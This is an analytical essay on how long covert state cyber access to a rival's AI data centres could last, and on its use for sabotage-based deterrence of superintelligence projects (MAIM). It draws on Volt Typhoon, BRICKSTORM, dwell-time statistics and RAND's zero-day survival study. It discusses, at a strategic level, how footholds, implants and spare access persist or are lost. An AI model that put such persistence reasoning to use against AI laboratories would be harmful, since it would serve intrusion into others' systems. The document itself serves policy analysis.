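# Keeping long-term covert access to a rival's AI infrastructure: how long it lasts and what using it costs

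## Why a state would want access in advance, and what counts as having it

Pre-positioned access is a hidden way into a rival's computer systems that a state gains and keeps for possible later use. Spies want it so they can read what the rival writes. Military planners want it so they can disrupt the rival's systems in a crisis. US agencies ascribe this second purpose to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group they found inside American infrastructure networks. Since 2025, some strategists have proposed that states should also be ready to sabotage AI projects that threaten other countries. Sabotage over computer networks is possible only if the state still has access when it decides to act.

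A state might need to use its access in two situations. It may conclude that a rival is close to building an AI system so capable that its owner could dominate everyone else. Or the two may have agreed to limit AI development, and one may suspect the other of secretly breaking the agreement. In both cases the time to respond could be short, though nobody knows how short.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a secret breach by one of two countries that have paused AI development, where the country that breaches trails the other by six months. If it resumes work on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and the follower's research capacity doubles every year in the model, so a breach that begins 24 months in closes the same gap in 5.74 months. Capacity has quadrupled by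 then, but the time only roughly halves because much of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and extra chips do not make ideas spread faster. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months, even if it resumes work on the first day. Gan's inputs are assumptions for an illustrative scenario, so the exact months deserve little weight. The more important result is that a longer pause leaves a cheated country less time, counted from the start of the breach rather than its discovery.

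Estimates differ far more for a rival that races openly. The main worry there is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces the next AI systems. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that, in most projections, this process would take months to years to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. They are answering David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who thinks it could take days to weeks. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that such a small gap between permitted work and decisive advantage would require other states to respond faster than looks practically achievable. The same worry applies to treaties. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an agreement that provides only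 for verification becomes unstable if states believe that a brief breach could bring decisive advantage before anyone else can respond.

Cyber operations often take too long to fit into windows of that length. Anonymous staff of the Dutch military intelligence service wrote in *All about access* (2022) that most of their operations take months, if not years. Often they have to work through other organisations first, because the target has no connection to the internet or its defences are too good to approach directly. They also write that nearly every operation needs tools that fit one particular environment, and they reject the idea of a general-purpose cyber weapon that a state can store and use against any target. American military sources give similar timescales. ALSSA, a joint centre of the US armed services, says an offensive operation follows weeks, months or years of intelligence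 gathering and development, and the Modern War Institute at West Point notes that reconnaissance alone sometimes takes years.

Timothy Neslony, a former White House director for military cyber policy, thinks much of this delay is self-inflicted. In *Cyber Operations Aren’t Slow — Our Thinking Is*, Neslony (2026) attributes it to US Cyber Command building its force on the patient habits of an intelligence agency. He wants the force to deliver results within 30 minutes by using automation, AI agents that handle reconnaissance, and authority for junior commanders to act. But his examples are hostage rescues and embassy evacuations. He accepts that operations against hardened targets take months or years, citing the one that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. A well-guarded AI project is also a hardened target. AI agents may shorten the preparation for such targets, but he gives no figures.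 On present evidence, a government that starts from nothing when the alarm comes will probably finish too late.

### The proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Superintelligence Strategy*, in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the reasoning. A state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it and can then undermine its rivals' security, or loses control of it and endangers everyone. Rivals have reason to fear both outcomes, so they would threaten to sabotage the project or sabotage it. A state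 that expects this may decide not to try to build superintelligence.

"Superintelligence Strategy" arranges the possible responses as an escalation ladder. Espionage is at the bottom, since a state must first learn what its rival is building. Next is covert sabotage, in which hackers or project insiders secretly working for another state degrade the work without revealing who is behind it. Overt cyberattacks follow, and then physical strikes on data centres. MIRI's analysis points out that the top rung is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The rival has a chance to back down at each step, and the attacker can find out whether a mild measure was enough before trying a harsher one.

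Almost all network attacks, unlike missile strikes, require access to the target's systems. An attacker can flood an internet connection with traffic from outside, but as the Dutch staff note, this makes the connection unusable only for a time. Network attacks are also the ones a government would most readily use. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists actions that China might take against an American project, from cyberattacks on training runs through missile strikes to nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere, and judges that their likelihood falls greatly as their severity rises. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

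The original paper calls the sabotage relatively easy. Hendrycks and Khoja later gave reasons: the hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in large, hot buildings that are hard to put underground; powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years; and security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax, so well-resourced states can get at their information. They add that cyber commands need little excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's data centres, because preparing disruption is their job even when tensions are low.

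These reasons do not all support the same rung. The size of the buildings is relevant to a missile strike, and the fragile supply chain is relevant to a blockade. Only lax security bears on entry over a network, and the evidence for it concerns reading information, which is easier than disrupting a training run. It also describes only current security. A state that could enter a laboratory in 2025 may not be able to in 2028, after the laboratory has hired guards, replaced its machines and moved its most important work. A mandate to prepare attacks also does not show that the preparations succeeded. The claim that sabotage is easy therefore assumes either that access lasts or that a state can always regain it in time.

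The wider literature on AI deterrence tends to state this requirement and move on. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes the stability of such a regime depend on each side having enough visibility into the other's work and enough capability to sabotage it. The proposal's own advocates, in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, call for the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities so that rivals take the threat seriously. More staff and better tools would help. But if the Dutch officers are right that every target needs its own operation, a budget for capabilities does not by itself put anyone inside a particular AI company. (Critics such as Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also doubt that even a successful attack would do much more than delay a project.)

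### What there is to get into

People speak of "access to an AI project" as though the project were one machine. It has many parts, and different organisations own them. Gan counts chips, data centres and electricity as "compute", the main input of an AI laboratory. For someone trying to get in, a longer list is more useful:

- chips, which do the arithmetic of training and running a model;
- servers, the computers that hold the chips, and the network equipment that joins thousands of them into a cluster;
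- software, which includes the operating systems, the programs that share out work among the servers, and the training code;
- buildings, with their power supply and cooling;
- suppliers, who make, deliver, update and repair all of the above;
- staff, from researchers and system administrators to electricians and cleaners.

Access to one part of a rival's AI infrastructure does not give access to the others. Someone who can open a supplier's invoices learns what equipment a site has bought but can't get into the equipment itself. It also matters how much of the infrastructure the access covers. Delaney considers computing power very centralised at present and relatively easy to sabotage. MIRI's essay points to hardware of different makes under different operators, and argues that the victim could notice an attack and switch off the power before the attack had spread to most of the machines.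 Both observations can be true, since a single enormous site may contain several systems that have little in common.

The vocabulary of intrusion has similar traps, because reporters and officials often use one word for several things. Five terms matter most.

- A vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone do what the system's owner does not intend. Example: a login page with a programming error that lets some visitors in without a password.
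- An exploit is a technique or a piece of code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Example: a program that provokes the error in that login page on purpose.
- An implant is covert software or hardware that an intruder leaves in a system in order to return. Example: a hidden program that is still on the server after the owner has repaired the login page.
- A foothold is any means of entry that a state holds in a rival's organisation, whether an implant, a stolen account, a compromised supplier or a recruited person. Example: the working password of a maintenance contractor.
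- A payload is the code that produces the effect. Example: a program that erases the disks of a communications network.

A state can hold some of these without the rest. Knowing about a vulnerability does not give it a foothold until someone uses the vulnerability to get in. A foothold without a payload allows reading and little else, and a payload is useless to a state that cannot deliver it. The War Zone's *The Truth About Cyber Warfare’s Impact On Airpower* describes a cyber weapon as code that its makers usually calibrate for a specific function in a specific system. Code intended for later use must either start by itself under set conditions or wait until its makers have re-established access.

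Most of the work in an operation goes into gaining and keeping access. The Dutch officers cite published models in which obtaining access makes up between 83 and 94 per cent of an operation, and they say this matches their own experience over almost ten years. These models divide an intrusion into stages, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to hours spent. Even so, access takes up enough of the work that a state would rather obtain it early, without time pressure.

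### Past entry, present access and ready access

When an official tells a minister "we have access" to a rival's laboratory, the sentence can carry any of three meanings:

1. Past entry: the state was once inside.
2. Present access: the state can get in today.
3. Ready access: the state can get in today, reach the system that matters and produce the intended effect on it.

Past entry is the easiest to prove but the least useful to a planner. The US Marine officers Neville and Chapman write in *On Cyber Force Employment* that cyber forces risk discovery between gaining access and attacking, and that changes to the network can end their access without warning. An administrator who retires an old server for unrelated reasons, for example, also removes whatever an intruder had hidden on it. The Dutch officers say a target that discovers an intruder can shut down the access fairly easily.

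A state that already has access still has much to do before it can use it. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science and technology, warn that minute details of configuration can change the outcome of a cyberattack. The people who hold the foothold may also not be the ones who would carry out the attack, and the Dutch officers doubt that one team can just hand its position to another. Login details are easy to pass on, but knowledge of how the network behaves, who uses it and what would look odd there builds up over years of working in it. Neslony judges footholds more harshly, as fragile, slow to turn into weapons and often unusable when they are needed.

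Whether a state has ready access also depends on what it wants to achieve. Delaney counts sabotage of an American AI project as significant only if it delays US development by at least six months. An intruder who could only spoil an afternoon's training would have ready access for minor disruption, but not for sabotage on that scale.

Ready access requires all three claims to be true, so it can be much less likely than any one of them. Suppose, with invented odds, that an old way in has a 70 per cent chance of still working, that if it works it has a 50 per cent chance of leading to the system that matters, and that the payload, once there, has a 50 per cent chance of doing what its makers intended. The chance of ready access is then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 18 per cent. A planner who looked only at the 70 per cent would overestimate the chance by a factor of four.

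### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a foreign intelligence service steals the account of a finance employee at a company that trains large AI models. For two years it reads the company's mail, learning the budget, the names of suppliers and the planned start date for training the next model. The company then announces that it will train this model at a new site.

An intelligence service that once entered a company's systems through an employee's account may no longer have access. It loses access when the employee resigns, or when the company starts requiring a physical security key at login, and it may not find out until it next tries the account and fails.

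Ready access was doubtful from the start, because a finance account opens mail and spreadsheets but not the machines that train models. The new site makes it more doubtful, because the site may not have existed when the service stole the account. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites about four months for the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and 12 months for the fastest planned one-gigawatt site, which would use roughly the output of a large power station. A service that reviewed its footholds once a year could find that the most important target had moved since the last review. If the service had stolen the account of an engineer who runs the old cluster, it would be closer to ready access, but it would still have to learn whether that account works at the new site and whether a payload for the old machines works on the new ones.

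The finance account still serves the espionage rung of the MAIM ladder well, since a state cannot object to a project it does not know about. It can also help the service find its next foothold, because the service can learn from the mail who is building the site and who will maintain it. The Dutch officers describe this kind of progress through secondary targets towards a primary one, but it takes time. If the alarm comes now, and the service has something like the 5.74 months of Gan's example, it may use all of them getting from the finance department to the cluster.

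The service could also use its access to delete the company's accounts. That would disrupt the company for a week, but the model would go on training at the new site. The company would investigate and probably find the stolen account, and the service would stop receiving the mail from which it had learned about budgets, suppliers and dates. Before any government counts on such a foothold, it needs to know whether access lasts while the people, machines and defences around it change, and what a state loses by using it.

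## How long footholds have lasted, and how to estimate survival

Most public evidence about how long hidden access lasts comes from victims who eventually found it. The closest public case to the access that AI deterrence would need is Volt Typhoon, the Chinese state group inside American infrastructure networks. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI published *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, which describes what they learned while helping the group's victims. The agencies had recently seen signs that the group had kept access to some victims' IT networks for at least five years. The victims were mainly communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some on Guam.

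The agencies judged with high confidence, based on the group's behaviour, that it wanted this access for disruption. Spies normally take documents, but once Volt Typhoon's hackers had working accounts, they did little except study the network. Security companies that investigated the group saw no data theft either. The choice of victims also suggested disruption, since a water utility presumably holds few secrets that would justify years of effort.

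The five-year figure shows that the group had access to IT networks, which hold an organisation's mail, files and accounts. It does not show that the group could control the operational technology (OT) that runs equipment such as pumps and power lines. The agencies believed that the group meant to move from IT to OT, and in some cases it already had the login details to do so. They confirmed one compromise in which it had reached a control system and was in a position to move to another.

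The access also needed upkeep. CISA describes the hackers returning to the same organisations over several years to check that they could still get in, and perhaps to improve their position. At one victim they probably took login details from three servers over four years, and at another they took them twice in nine months. Stolen logins lose value as employees leave and passwords change, so a state that gained access in 2019 and never returned could not expect its access to last as long. But each return gives the victim another chance to notice.

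### Whether the campaign failed

Officials and investigators disagree about how much of this access survived its exposure. Western governments first disclosed the Volt Typhoon campaign in May 2023. Nearly a year later, Rob Joyce, the outgoing director of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, said investigators were "still finding victims", according to The Record's *US is still chasing down pieces of Chinese hacking operation*. In 2025, Kristina Walter, who directed the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, said the hackers had wanted to stay in American networks quietly for a very long time but had "really failed", according to TechRadar's *NSA says Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure*.

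The Record's *NSA* covers the same event more fully. In it, Brett Leatherman of the FBI said publicity had forced the hackers to pull back, change their tactics and abandon earlier methods. Walter added that, after the 2024 advisory, infrastructure owners had contacted the agencies to confirm that they too had found the group in their networks. She gave no further details, so her claim covers only the footholds that people found and doesn't show how many remained.

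Early in 2026, however, Rob Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, said that Volt Typhoon was still very active and still embedding itself in American infrastructure. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* quotes him as saying that there are compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find". He thinks that several of the largest electricity companies can already find and remove the group, but that many water utilities will never be able to. Dragos also reported that during 2025 the hackers began to interact directly with devices connected to operational technology (OT) networks, which control physical machinery. China denies any involvement.

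Both sides have a stake in the answer. The NSA wanted to show that exposing hackers works, and Dragos sells the help that utilities would need if it doesn't. But much of what they say is compatible, because individual footholds can survive wherever nobody checks for them, even after a campaign has been exposed and its victims know what to look for.

A campaign can also survive by replacing the footholds it loses. Dragos describes a separate group, which it calls SYLVANITE, that breaks into utilities and passes the access to Volt Typhoon. The Dutch officers doubted that one team could simply hand its position to another. If Dragos is right, China can do this often enough to justify using separate groups. Volt Typhoon's long record then shows that a persistent state can be inside some American utilities in most years, but not that a particular foothold in a particular utility will still be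 there when a crisis begins. Deterring a single AI project requires a foothold in that specific target to last.

### Dwell times

Security companies publish a broader measure, dwell time, which is the time between an intrusion and its discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the Google-owned company's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before.

That figure includes criminals who want their victims to notice them, so it doesn't show that pre-positioning is hopeless for states. Ransomware gangs lock a company's files and then demand payment, and in 44 per cent of Mandiant's ransomware cases the attackers themselves told the victim about the intrusion. The median was 122 days for espionage, and the same for cases in which North Koreans had obtained jobs as IT workers.

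The rise in the median from 11 to 14 days is weak evidence that intruders are getting better at hiding. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who runs Mandiant's consulting business, thinks the rise probably reflects their growing skill at evading defences. The full report puts more weight on the number of espionage and North Korean cases, and its other figures fit that explanation well. Espionage groups doubled from 8 to 16 per cent of the groups that Mandiant observed, while financially motivated ones fell from 55 to 41 per cent. A larger share of slow intruders raises the median even if no intruder has become harder to find. Victims were also the first to detect the intrusion in 52 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent a year earlier.

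*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that hackers with suspected links to China stayed undetected in American organisations for much longer, 393 days on average, using an implant called BRICKSTORM. The victims included law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology companies. An AI laboratory has more in common with these than with a water utility, so this may be the most relevant public figure.

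The average is still a rough figure. It is a mean, which a few very long cases can pull up, whereas Mandiant's 122 days is a median. Many of the intrusions had also lasted longer than the victims kept their network records, so investigators often could not establish how the hackers had got in, and some hackers may have arrived earlier than the surviving evidence suggests. In several cases, investigators found the implant only in old backups. An average that includes such cases measures how long intrusions went unnoticed, and the hackers may have lost or abandoned their implants well before anyone discovered them.

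### What discovered intrusions leave out

A planner wants to know what share of footholds still work after one year, or after five. Measuring that would require listing every foothold a state gained in a given year and following all of them. CISA and Mandiant have no such list and see only the footholds that somebody discovered. Relying on discovered cases biases survival estimates in several ways.

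The agencies' statement that Volt Typhoon kept access to some victims for at least five years does not show what share of its footholds lasted that long. If, to use invented numbers, the group had entered 500 networks in 2019, the statement would be true whether it still had access to five of them in 2024 or to 400. Nobody outside the group knows how many networks it entered, and The Record reports that US officials consider any number they give likely to be an underestimate.

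Long-lived footholds are also more likely to be present when an investigator looks. A state might enter 100 networks every year, losing access to 50 of them after a month and to the other 50 after five years. An investigator who could inspect all the networks on a single day would find about 250 long-lived footholds and about four short-lived ones. She would conclude that almost all footholds last for years, although half of them last a month.

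Other omissions push the estimate down. The best-hidden footholds may never enter the statistics, which is Lee's point about the utilities. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports that Google expects companies may keep finding traces of the BRICKSTORM campaign for at least two more years. Discovery also cuts a foothold's life short, often because another victim has raised the alarm. A foothold that investigators found after 393 days might have worked for another thousand if nobody had told the victim to search.

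Dwell-time statistics omit footholds that an IT department removes by accident, for example when it retires an old server, because the department has no incident to report. Such removals may be a common way for access to end.

It is hard to say which of these errors is larger, and the differences between the victims and an AI laboratory add another. CISA notes that some of Volt Typhoon's victims were small organisations with limited security that provided critical services to larger ones. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing can afford better defenders and replaces its equipment faster. But Hendrycks and Khoja consider security at most AI laboratories remarkably lax. The five-year cases show that long access is possible against weak defenders, but they are much less useful for estimating how often it would happen against strong ones.

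### How long secret flaws last

Data from the attacker's side can avoid part of this problem, because an attacker knows about items that nobody else has found. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, obtained such data on zero-days, which are software flaws with no available fix. A private group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY, gave them records of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and the flaws those exploits used. In conference slides with the same title, Ablon treats BUSBY as a stand-in for a nation state.

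Many of the flaws were still secret when the records ended. Averaging only the flaws that had become public would have underestimated how long flaws stay secret, because it would have left out the flaws that were still secret. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. A flaw that had been secret for six years when the records ended counted as lasting at least six years. They applied this method to the 127 flaws that had a known discovery date and were clearly either secret or public.

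A quarter of these flaws became public within about a year and a half of discovery, and half within 5.07 years. Another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. To calculate a mean, Ablon and Bogart had to extend the curve beyond the end of their data, so they assumed that a flaw faces the same risk of discovery every year. This gave a mean of 6.9 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84 years. The lifespans of individual flaws varied far more than this interval, which applies only to the mean.

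They also calculated that other people find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of a stock of zero-days each year. That is lower than the mean life of 6.9 years implies, since at a constant risk others should find more than 13 per cent a year. The method probably explains part of the gap. The 5.7 per cent is the median of yearly results, so unusually bad years barely affect it, and it counts flaws that BUSBY had held for only part of a year. The difference matters for planning, because after five years a stock that loses 5.7 per cent a year has 75 per cent left, while one with a mean life of 6.9 years has 48 per cent left.

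Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out another limit: the study measures how often flaws become public, but not how often a rival's spies find them in secret. This is a serious gap for the American debate over whether the government should report flaws to vendors. It matters less here because an attacker loses a flaw when the target repairs it, and the target usually does so after the flaw becomes public.

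A more important omission is flaws that programmers removed by accident, when they rewrote software without knowing the flaw was there. Ablon and Bogart excluded 21 such flaws, of 207 in total, from the survival analysis because they still worked in old versions. Yet exploit developers told the researchers that most of their own exploits stop working because the code changes, and fewer because someone else finds the flaw. Against a target that always runs the newest version, a flaw's useful life may be well below 6.9 years.

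The figures are also best treated as historical. The records end in March 2016, long before AI systems could search code for flaws, and Ablon warns that the results apply only to similar datasets.

Even an exact figure for how long flaws stay secret would not show how long an implant lasts. An implant can keep working after the flaw that let it in is fixed, as the hidden program behind the repaired login page did. It can also be lost when the company scraps the server, even if the flaw is still secret and would work elsewhere. According to CISA, Volt Typhoon relied mainly on valid accounts to stay inside its victims' networks, and using those accounts did not require any flaw to stay secret.

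Planners can still use the lifespan of a flaw to judge how easily a state could get back in. Ablon and Bogart's findings are fairly encouraging for attackers. BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a usable flaw into a working exploit, not counting the time needed to find the flaw. Ablon and Bogart conclude that a few spare flaws may be enough as a reserve, but they advise planners to rely on any one zero-day mostly for short-term operations. A state that will accept any way into a widely used product can plan further ahead than one that depends on a single flaw.

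### Why cyber capabilities expire

In *A Matter of Time*, the political scientist Max Smeets calls cyberweapons transitory, meaning that they can cause harm only for a limited time, though the harm itself may be permanent. All weapons age, but he argues that cyberweapons differ from others in kind as well as in degree. One reason to think so is that the target can make a cyberweapon useless without building a countermeasure. A routine software update can be enough, and the people who install it may never know that it had this effect.

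In six propositions, Smeets attributes differences in how long capabilities last to the three parts of a cyberweapon (the flaw it exploits, the access it uses and the payload it carries) and to the characteristics of the attacker and the defender.

The public evidence supports some of these explanations better than others. Lee's contrast between large electricity companies and water utilities suggests that the same intruder using similar methods may keep access for years against one defender and lose it against another. Volt Typhoon's repeated visits suggest that access lasts longer when the attacker has the staff to maintain it. An attacker with few staff might gain the same foothold but lose it the next time passwords change.

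The evidence on the type of flaw gives the theory less support. Ablon and Bogart tested whether a flaw's lifespan depended on the type of programming error, the affected platform, whether the source code was open, or the class of exploit. They found no statistically significant difference. Their sample was too small to rule one out, and Smeets may have other distinctions in mind. But for now, a planner can't use a flaw's technical category to choose a durable way in.

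Smeets argues that because capabilities expire, a state must keep paying to replace them, which favours great powers and calls for a different kind of funding from that of conventional weapons. Smeets adds that expiry changes the incentives to cooperate with allies and may explain why states deploy cyberweapons much less often than they use espionage tools. For the sabotage of AI projects, the point about funding is the most practical. A missile bought this year will probably still fly in five years, but a government that pays for access to a rival's data centre this year may have to pay again next year, with no certainty that the second attempt will succeed.

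### The arithmetic of survival

If access faces the same risk of loss every year, its chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is its mean life in years and *e* is about 2.718. A mean life of 6.9 years gives an 87 per cent chance of surviving one year and a 48 per cent chance of surviving five. Across RAND's range for the mean, the five-year chance runs from 40 to 57 per cent. Researchers who model the timing of cyberattacks call the one-year chance for unused access its persistence.

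The estimate depends far more on which duration goes into the formula than on any such margin of error. The table uses three published figures as if each measured how long a foothold lasts.

| Figure used | Survives one year | Survives five years |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 122 days for espionage (Mandiant) | 13% | almost none |
| Mean of 393 days for BRICKSTORM (Yoder and colleagues) | about 40% | 1% |
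| Mean of 6.9 years for zero-days (Ablon and Bogart) | 87% | 48% |

None of the rows is a sound estimate of how long footholds survive. The top two come from intrusions that investigators discovered, and the last describes flaws rather than footholds. But a government adviser could quote any of them in good faith, and the advice about keeping access would range from "we will almost certainly lose it" to "we have an even chance". Readers therefore need to know what a survival figure for cyber access measures before relying on it.

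An operation often needs several things to go right at once. Suppose the way into a training cluster passes through three products, and the attacker needs a separate zero-day in each. If each flaw has a 48 per cent chance of lasting five years, independently of the others, the chance that all three last is 0.48 × 0.48 × 0.48, or 11 per cent. If any one of the three would be enough, the chance that at least one lasts is 86 per cent.

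Intruders keep spares because any single foothold may be lost. Yoder and colleagues found that the BRICKSTORM hackers typically worked through one compromised device and kept two or more others as backups. If each of three footholds has a 20 per cent chance of surviving until the state needs it, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. That leaves about a 49 per cent chance that at least one survives, more than double the chance with a single foothold.

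But the losses may not be independent. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the company will rebuild its systems before the crisis, and that a rebuild would remove all three footholds. If it does not rebuild, each foothold has a 40 per cent chance of surviving. Each still has a 20 per cent chance overall, as before, but the chance that at least one remains is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), or 39 per cent.

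More spares do not make up for the loss of ten percentage points. If losses were independent, 11 footholds would give a more than 90 per cent chance that at least one survives, but with the shared risk of a rebuild, that chance cannot exceed 50 per cent however many there are, because half the time the rebuild removes them all. Beyond a handful of spares, a state gains more from one foothold that would survive the rebuild than from ten more that would not.

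### Which assumptions are weakest

A government is most likely to misjudge its backups by assuming that they fail independently. Footholds that the same people gained with the same tools in the same company tend to fail together. Mandiant has published a scanner for BRICKSTORM, and a company that runs it everywhere may find the backups along with the main implant. Footholds in different companies can also fail together, as happened when infrastructure owners read the 2024 advisory and then found Volt Typhoon in their own networks. Discovery does not always remove every foothold, though. In one BRICKSTORM case, the hackers installed a new implant after the victim had begun investigating.

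If the three flaws in the chain tend to survive or fail together, for instance because the company updates all its software at the same time or not at all, the chance that all three last is higher than 11 per cent. It can't exceed 48 per cent, the chance for a single flaw. Assuming independence therefore underestimates how likely a state is to keep access that needs every link of a chain, although it overestimates the chance for a state that has spares.

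The assumption of a constant rate of loss is also doubtful. Ablon and Bogart chose it because it fitted their data reasonably well, but it predicts that 80 per cent of flaws survive the first year and a half, when only 75 per cent did. Footholds probably fit it less well, because some are much better hidden than others. Suppose that half of a state's footholds have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year and the other half have a 30 per cent chance. After one year, 60 per cent remain. A planner who assumed the same survival rate every year would expect 8 per cent to remain after five years, but about 30 per cent would, nearly all from the well-hidden half. An average taken over the first year can thus make long survival look rarer than it is. Several quiet years can make it look more common than it is, because a large one-off event, such as a move to a new data centre, may suddenly end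 a foothold that has lasted for years.

The weakest step in the estimate is applying the published figures to an AI laboratory. The 6.9-year figure is for a flaw rather than a foothold, and the 393-day figure comes from intrusions that investigators happened to find at other kinds of company. The 20 per cent chance of survival used in the examples is invented. If each foothold in an AI company had a 5 per cent chance instead, the chance that at least one of three independent footholds survived would be only about 14 per cent.

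A state can reduce this uncertainty by checking that its access still works. If it confirmed this last month, the remaining risk is that it has lost access since then, which is only about one per cent at 87 per cent persistence. This may be why Volt Typhoon's hackers kept going back. Each visit also gives the victim a chance to detect them, so a state can't keep its knowledge of its access up to date without risking detection.

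All these percentages are for present access. The chance that one of three footholds survives is 39 per cent, but the chance of ready access is about 10 per cent, using the invented odds given earlier for reaching the right system and for the payload working.

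## Whether access survives new chips and new data centres

When a company renews its hardware, it may retire the machine that holds an intruder's foothold, which ends the access. Or it may keep that machine running but move its important work to newer machines that the intruder never reached, which makes the access less useful.

Suppose a state has an implant on the servers where a company trains its best model. Scrapping those servers would remove the implant. But if the company uses them to run a customer-service chatbot and trains its next model elsewhere, the implant keeps working and is no longer on the servers used for training. Under the survival estimates above, this would count as continued access, because only removal counts as a loss.

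### How quickly old machines leave

New AI chips arrive about once a year. Nvidia, their largest designer, describes a "one-year product cadence" in its annual report for fiscal 2026. Its Blackwell Ultra systems began shipping in mid-2025, and the first production shipments of their successor, Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026 (Observer, *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips*, 2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, expects the next generation, Feynman, in 2028. The schedule can slip. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive said the roadmap was intact, but he did not address rumours that a new rack design would be a year late (Shilov, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, 2026).

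Customers do not replace their chips every time Nvidia releases new ones. Its Hopper chips first shipped in 2022. In November 2026, according to Observer, the company said that customers renewing multi-year rentals of them had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Owners have little reason to scrap machines that earn more than they did when new. Company accounts state a useful life for servers, but this is the period over which the company spreads their cost, and a server can stay in use for longer or be retired sooner. Servers also break down, so an implant on a single server can be lost even without a planned upgrade.

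When an owner does replace a system, it may replace much more than the AI chips. Nvidia presents the Rubin platform as seven chips that work together, including the central processor and the networking parts. An intruder with one foothold in a cluster's servers and a spare in its network equipment could therefore lose both in the same month. This shared risk is why three footholds were worth less than they seemed in the earlier rebuild example.

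### How growth dilutes access

Dilution depends on how fast the rival's computing power grows. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. The performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7. At that rate, a leading system has 40 per cent of the performance of the leading system one year later, about 6 per cent after three years and about 1 per cent after five.

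Growth has been faster since then. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single data centre has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024. This estimate rests on ten observations, most of them inferred from satellite images and permits. When Epoch AI varied the data to allow for errors, the annual growth factor ranged from 2.3 to 5.1. At those rates, a site that was once the largest could, three years later, have between 8 per cent and less than 1 per cent of the largest site's computing power.

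| What grows | Growth per year | Old system's share after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of leading systems, 2019–2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | 2.5× | 40% | 6% | 1% |
| Computing power of the largest site since August 2024 (Epoch AI) | 3.3× | 30% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Number of chips in leading systems, 2019–2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | 1.6× | 63% | 24% | 10% |

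The last row differs so much because only about half of the growth came from adding chips, and the rest came from using better ones. An intruder in the older system would reach a quarter as many chips as the new one has, but they would do only 6 per cent as much work.

These figures all compare one leading system with another, so they do not show what share of a company's whole stock the old system makes up, or whether the same people run both. The Colossus sites, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) built, illustrate the problem. Epoch AI puts the original Colossus at the equivalent of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in September 2024, when it was the largest site in Epoch AI's records. By late November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1,475,000, according to Epoch AI's directory. The 2024 machines come to about 7 per cent of that, almost exactly what growth of 3.3 times a year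 predicts. But the original site had also grown, to about 280,000, or 19 per cent of Colossus 2. An intruder whose access had spread with the site would have lost much less than one who reached only the first machines.

Dilution also happens in jumps. The largest site changed five times between October 2025 and May 2026, among data centres owned by Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A state that wanted constant access to the largest American site would have needed access to three companies in eight months. But Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so access to the leading site could stay undiluted for a year and then lose most of its value within months.

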